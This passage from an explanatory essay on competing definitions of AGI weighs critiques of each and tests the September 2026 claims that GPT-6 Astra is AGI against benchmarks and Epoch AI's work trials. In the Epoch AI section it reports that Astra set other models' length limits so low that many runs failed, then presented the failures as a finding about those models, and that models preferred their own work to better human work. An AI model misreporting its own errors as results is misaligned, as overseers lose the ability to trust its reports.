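| Chollet: acquire skills efficiently | Inconsistent, because he calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense | He states the limit |
| Morris and colleagues: perform a wide range of tasks at human level or above | Infeasible with finite resources | A wide range needn't be an infinite one |
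| Legg and Hutter: achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Infeasible, because it covers everything computable | It is a scale, and nobody has to reach the top |
| OpenAI Charter: outperform people at most valuable work | Inconsistent, because it covers only valuable work, and unassessable, because the tasks keep growing | Evaluators can test a sample of jobs |

The Charter's wording appears twice in their own table, once credited by mistake to Morris and colleagues.

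This became a public quarrel in December 2025. Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, had called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast, and Hassabis replied that he was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. They accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means acting intelligently in every computable environment. Their standard, the ability to learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data, is too easy to meet. Given unlimited time, a laptop that tried out every possible program could find a good one for an enormous range of tasks. Hardly anyone would call it intelligent, because most of those tasks would take it longer than the age of the universe. A definition of intelligence therefore has to include speed and efficiency,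 as Goldfeder and colleagues say.

But the argument on LeCun's side also proves less than intended. A person can learn plumbing, chess and Finnish, while the chess engine Stockfish can't learn plumbing or Finnish. "General" is a reasonable word for that difference, even though people can do only a small fraction of everything possible.

### What the "no free lunch" theorem assumes

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite a 1997 theorem by David Wolpert and William Macready as mathematical support. The theorem shows that no search method beats any other when results are averaged over all possible problems. A similar result holds for learning from examples.

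A lamp flashes three times, each time red or blue. Two learners see the first two flashes and guess the third. One always guesses that the second colour will repeat, and the other always guesses that it will change. The third flash repeats the second in four of the eight possible sequences (red-red-red, blue-red-red, red-blue-blue and blue-blue-blue) and changes in the other four. If all eight are equally likely, each learner is right half the time, and no other strategy can do better.

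Now suppose the lamp's colour repeats three times out of four. The first learner is right 75 per cent of the time and the second 25 per cent. The theorem no longer applies, because it depends on giving every possible problem equal weight.

Most definitions of AGI make no such assumption. The tasks people do come from a world with a lot of regularity, where objects fall, prices stay similar from one day to the next, and sentences have grammar. A system that exploits this regularity can outperform another on all of those tasks. It would do worse on problems with no regularity, such as guessing random digits, but nobody needs those solved. Hassabis accepted that the theorem forces some specialisation in practice, according to Particle News' *Musk backs Hassabis in public clash with LeCun over general intelligence*.

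Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy can't spread it over infinitely many tasks, since each would get almost nothing. This would be decisive if every task needed separate effort, but one skill can serve many tasks. Someone who learns to count, for example, can use that skill in shopping, cooking and music. Dhar and colleagues derive a bound on a learner's error that shrinks by a factor of about √n when n related tasks are learned together. With 16 tasks, the bound falls to about a quarter of its value for one task.

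Sharing doesn't always help, because transfer between tasks can be negative. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore expect a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry to do worse than a specialist at each. They may be right, but that would count only against a definition of AGI that required the system to beat specialists, not against one that required the abilities of an educated adult.

### Universal intelligence

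In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that requires neither a list of abilities nor a human baseline. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure multiplies the agent's success in each environment, from 0 to 1, by a weight of 2^(−K) and adds up the results. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Genewein and colleagues borrowed this score for their scale from AGI to superintelligence.

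Three invented environments are enough to show how the weights behave.

| Environment | K | Weight | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the lit button | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Continue a pattern of lights | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Escape from a maze | 6 | 1/64 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Score** | | | **0.250** | **0.164** | **0.078** |

Agent A can only press a lit button, yet it scores higher than B, which is moderately good at everything, and C, which has mastered both harder tasks. The real sum has infinitely many terms, but it also gives simple environments more weight. Because the weights are unequal, the "no free lunch" theorem doesn't imply that all agents score the same on this measure.

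The ranking also depends on the language the programs are written in. If that language had a one-bit command for producing the maze, the maze's weight would rise to 1/2. C would then score 0.563, B 0.406 and A still 0.25, which reverses the order although no agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged practical obstacles to turning their measure into a test. *Pathways to AGI* calls it powerful for building theory but notes that it leaves out limits on resources. A judge can take from the measure the idea that intelligence means succeeding in many environments, but can't use it to determine whether a particular product is intelligent enough.

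### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues prefer a system that can learn to exceed people at any task, and they would measure it by how fast it learns. This alternative does not clearly meet two of their own three conditions. They call the definition of Morris and colleagues infeasible, yet exceeding people at any task is a higher standard than matching them at many. They argue that the system only has to be able to learn each task and needn't have mastered them all at once. That makes the goal more feasible, provided that the system has the resources to specialise again whenever the work changes.

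Assessing it is the bigger difficulty. Timing a system as it learns 20 tasks shows only how fast it learns those 20. To establish that it could exceed people at *any* task, an evaluator would need an ever-growing collection of tests, which is the same objection raised against the Charter's definition. A well-chosen sample of tasks would help, but it would help just as much in testing the Charter's definition.

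The paper's measure can also disagree with its definition. One system might surpass the best people at nine of ten tasks after a day's practice on each, but never manage the tenth. Another might surpass them at all ten after a month's practice on each. The first is about 30 times as fast on the tasks it can learn, but only the second meets the definition. The paper also doesn't say how fast a system must learn.

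Goldfeder and colleagues also do not define usefulness. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible criteria, but consider the choice largely separate from their argument. Yet that choice determines which tasks outside the human range a system must be able to learn. Their proposal is a good reason to add a measure of learning speed to a profile, but it does not settle what the system has to learn.

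### Should people give up on AGI?

Some critics would abandon AGI as a goal rather than define it better. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the word creates a false impression of agreement and makes political and ethical choices look technical. They count eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including handling a variety of tasks and performing in ways that surprise people.

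They also describe a "generality debt", which researchers build up when they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. For example, a hospital might buy a general assistant without deciding whether it will sort emergency patients or write letters, and then discover that nobody has tested it properly for either. They recommend that researchers pursue several specific goals. If the field needs a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

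Kapoor and Narayanan deny that AGI is a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, whose builders could see at once that it worked and whose use had immediate effects. They argue that AGI has no such moment because no level of capability has special significance and new technology takes decades to spread through an economy. They also distinguish capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on what people allow the system to do, so a system capable of running a bank has no power over one until someone gives it access.

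They conclude that a company's declaration of AGI has no implications for businesses or governments. That is too strong, since the Microsoft contract shows that a declaration can matter a great deal if people have agreed in advance that it will. Their argument about thresholds is better. When abilities are as uneven as they are in current systems, a total score can rise from 94 to 95 without any particular consequence. They accept that AI could speed up its own development without limit, with sudden effects, but point out that definitions of AGI don't measure this. A system might meet one of those definitions and still be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without meeting the definition.

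Toner would replace the word "AGI" with milestones, each with a stated consequence. Fully automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and an AI that could supply its own energy and chips could do without people. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra also called for clearer milestones in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, after the writer Dean Ball said that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI or at least met OpenAI's definition.

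Specific milestones are more useful for planning, because a government worried about automated research can watch for that directly. But some milestones raise the same problems of definition as AGI. To recognise AI "as adaptable as humans", another item on Toner's list, someone would have to decide which humans, on which tasks, and after how much practice. The critics' case is strongest against using the concept of AGI to choose what to build or to predict when society will change. A company's claim to have built AGI would still need checking, and a judge would have to ask which definition the company is using and whether the system meets it.

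## Applying the definitions to the September 2026 claims that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within three days OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang had both said that AGI was here. Neither gave a definition or a threshold, so anyone checking the claim has to supply them.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

At a press briefing, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might later look back on Astra as the model that began that era, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Android Authority reports that he personally thinks "we're there" but that OpenAI isn't officially calling the model AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he leaves users to decide whether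 Astra qualifies.

Brockman was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but that this hadn't happened. He said the model that crosses most people's threshold might be Astra, its predecessor or its successor. His claim is about a period more than a product, so no test of Astra could refute it.

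Huang was more definite, posting "AGI has arrived" on 6 September and crediting Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that he first said OpenAI had trained it on 300,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, then deleted that post and said 100,000. He also promised 400,000 more chips. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

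It was Huang's second such announcement of the year. If he was right the first time, in March, then Astra can't have brought AGI in September. Fortune's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026) reported the March claim, which TechSpot notes he based on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

### How researchers responded

Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang does, because Nvidia sells AI chips. That incentive is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't make his claim false.

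Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first remark is weaker criticism than it sounds, because Goertzel is an accomplished researcher and a system that could do everything he can would be well above the human median. His objection therefore depends on the lack of creativity, which neither of the two ten-part lists measures under a separate heading.

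Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but a few such failures would rule Astra out only under a definition that requires every human ability, and most definitions allow some exceptions.

Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said that Astra hadn't achieved AGI, because no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge it by. But her reason supports only the conclusion that nobody can say whether it had. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

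Unlike Brockman and Huang, Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, defined AGI before judging whether it had arrived. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines it as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Mollick judged Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI because it still fell well behind people on important parts of many tasks. Readers can therefore dispute his definition and his verdict separately.

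### What Astra's scores measure

The AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, reviewed the evidence a week after the launch. It found results relevant to several proposed components of general intelligence, but also found components on which nobody had tested Astra. Apart from the ARC-AGI-3 games, most of the results came from OpenAI. The table compares Astra's scores on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, with the best score the page lists for another company's model.

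| Benchmark | What it asks a model to do | GPT-6 Astra | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems that have a checkable answer | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Carry out tasks in desktop software, using the screen, mouse and keyboard | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| AutomationBench | Complete office workflows that run across several business applications | 41.4% | 31.4% |
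| Agents' Last Exam | Complete long professional tasks on a computer | 59.3% | 55.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do technical work by typing commands | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert-level questions in many academic subjects | 57.2% | 65.0% |

The mathematics result is excellent. Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

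The office results are harder to interpret. OpenAI's score on OSWorld 2.0 gives credit for partly finished tasks, so Astra's 72.6 per cent doesn't mean it completed nearly three-quarters of them. Some partly finished work is useless, such as a customs form that is only 70 per cent filled in. On AutomationBench, Astra scored more than double the 18.1 per cent of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but still earned less than half the available score.

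OpenAI gives no human score for any of the six tests, so the results can show that Astra beats other models, but not whether it performs at the 50th or the 99th percentile of people.

Astra's lead over other models was also small. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it a score of 166 on Epoch AI's combined index, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part but trailed Fable on software engineering, 164 to 167. OpenAI's own page shows Astra behind Fable 5.1 on another broad index, from Artificial Analysis, 61.2 to 65.7. If these scores are evidence of AGI, Anthropic had about as good a claim to it as OpenAI.

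### The Marcus-Brundage test

In his reply to Huang, Marcus pointed to a test that he had designed with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. The two had made a bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027, and chose ten tasks to settle it:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and when to laugh.
2. Understand a new novel beyond its literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making things up.
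4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

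According to the AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage regard success on at least eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Tasks 7, 8 and 9 call for prize-worthy achievements that are beyond almost everyone. A system would need at least one of these to reach eight, even if it did the other seven tasks perfectly.

Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, since Marcus also helped develop the Hendrycks definition. The objection would be decisive if passing the test were necessary for AGI, because hardly any human would pass. The test is more reasonable as a sufficient condition, because a single system that passed eight of these tasks would be hard to dismiss as narrow. A system that passed six might still match an educated adult.

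No published evaluation appears to have run Astra on all ten tasks. Its success on the ARC-AGI-3 games is relevant to task 4, although those games are much simpler than most commercial ones. It has also formalised at least one very difficult proof, which is relevant to task 10. Astra is still far short of eight demonstrated successes, mostly because nobody has tested it on the other tasks.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

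Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In the first full round, in October, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a checklist for each task and applied the same standards that Epoch AI applies to its employees. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

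Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shared the lead with an average of 65 per cent. A manager would still have rejected or sent back every one of the tasks. They explain that the score doesn't amount to two-thirds of an employee's work, because models tend to satisfy the easier items on a checklist and someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the length limit for other models' answers so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return any answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

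In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including newer ones. None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two scored about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also chose their own work over better work by people.

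The 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark scores suggests that benchmarks are an unreliable guide to professional ability. The models failed every remaining task, but this is less striking because Epoch AI had dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it. The sample is also small and comes from one research organisation, so it provides little evidence about bookkeeping or sales.

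### Astra against each definition

The table applies the definitions to GPT-6 Astra as it stood in September 2026. "Untested" means that the published evidence doesn't settle the matter.

| Definition | What Astra would have to do | Verdict | Evidence that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Not met | Hong and colleagues found that all its work for Epoch AI needed revision; it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench |
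| Hendrycks and colleagues | Score 100 points across ten abilities | Untested | Nobody has published its scores on the ten abilities |
| DeepMind: Morris and colleagues | Reach the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Untested | Nobody has compared it with skilled adults over a wide enough range |
| DeepMind: Burnell and colleagues | Reach the median of a broad adult sample on ten faculties, one possible threshold | Untested | No such sample has taken the same tests |
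| Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation | Learn any skill a person can, as efficiently | Untested | It learned unfamiliar games efficiently, but that is one kind of skill |
| Agüera y Arcas | Attempt an open-ended range of tasks, including ones nobody trained it for | Met | One model handles mathematics, office software, programming and a robot arm |

The Charter's definition is the only one that Astra clearly fails. Epoch AI's 11 tasks alone wouldn't be enough to show this, but they are desk work, where a language model should be strongest. Much paid work is physical, and even the later GPT-6.2 Astra couldn't load laundry into a washing machine.

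The launch page doesn't report Astra's score on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work, which compares models' output with that of professionals. The newsletter Tech Trenches says the omission is worth asking about, but accepts that a high score wouldn't have proved AGI, because GDPval sets one-off tasks and most jobs last for months. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI's work on a freelance project is at least as good as a professional's. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports a best rate of 15.8 per cent, achieved by Claude Fable 5. Astra wasn't among the models tested, so this result isn't evidence for or against it.

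The verdict on the Hendrycks list depends on whether the judge tests only the model or also the software around it. A judge who tested only the frozen model could mark the list "not met" on memory storage alone, whatever the other nine scores were. But in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes during a long session and search the earlier parts of it. Brockman told Stratechery that whether memory is in the weights or on a scratchpad is a detail. If Astra's notes carried over to a new session, it might earn some of the ten points for memory storage, but nobody has published such a result.

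Some scores on the launch page seem relevant to the gaps but measure different abilities. Astra scored 96.3 per cent on finding passages in very long inputs, but this doesn't test long-term memory because the text was in its input throughout. It also did well at reading printed string quartets, which tests sight, while the Hendrycks list includes judging music by ear.

The most relevant other evidence under Chollet's definition predates Astra. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models showed little sign of learning from experience when they played the same complex board game repeatedly. Astra might do better, but finding out would require testing it on the game.

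Agüera y Arcas's definition is met, but by his own account language models met it years ago. Another definition hasn't been met, and someone still has to test whether the rest have been. Much of the testing for the Hendrycks list requires only a subscription and time. None of the six rows therefore contains evidence that AGI arrived in September 2026.

### Why a stronger model's results don't count

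Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof and that Astra only formalised and verified it, though some readers took the result as support for the claims about Astra.

Astra deserves credit for the checking, which is difficult, but not for finding the proof, because a definition of AGI applies to one system. If a judge could pool results from separate systems, Stockfish, AlphaFold and a translation program would together cover an impressive range of abilities, even though none of them is general.

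If OpenAI instead sold a service in which Astra could call on the stronger model, the judge could treat the two as one system and test them together. The service would then have to pass the other tests in that configuration too.

The proof is more relevant to Brockman's wider claim. Axios reports that he believes OpenAI as a company has reached AGI, which an unreleased model could make true even if Astra falls short. Outsiders can't check this without access to that model, and one great proof doesn't show that the model can retain new information from one day to the next.

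By the same rule, other models' failures don't count against GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's November study tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so the evidence against GPT-6 Astra has to come from the October round.

### Who can declare AGI under a contract

For several years, the meaning of AGI affected who could use OpenAI's technology. From 2019, Microsoft's commercial rights covered only "pre-AGI technologies", and OpenAI's board could decide when AGI had arrived (Willison, 2026). OpenAI could therefore end Microsoft's rights by applying a definition as loose as the one in its Charter.

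A later agreement introduced the $100 billion profit test, which made financial results, rather than technical judgment, the basis for deciding whether AGI had been reached. The test had little to do with intelligence, since market size and pricing could determine whether a product passed, however capable it was.

In October 2025 the companies changed the process again, so that an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI before it took effect. The panel would have needed a definition, a set of tests and a threshold, and its choices could have decided who held valuable rights.

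The latest published terms of Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, dated 27 April 2026, don't mention AGI. Microsoft (2026) says its licence to OpenAI's technology runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in force. The announcement only summarises the agreement, but Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* reports that Brockman said the same in September. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and had become more of a mission concept.

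Under those terms, Brockman's claim that AGI had arrived had no effect on Microsoft's rights or payments, and no panel had to examine it.

Other contracts may still depend on a milestone of this kind. Under Amazon's agreement to invest in OpenAI, a "Mandatory Funding Event" would oblige Amazon to buy its remaining shares within five business days. GeekWire reports that the definition of that event is blacked out in the public filing, so outsiders can't tell whether it involves AGI or who decides whether it has happened.
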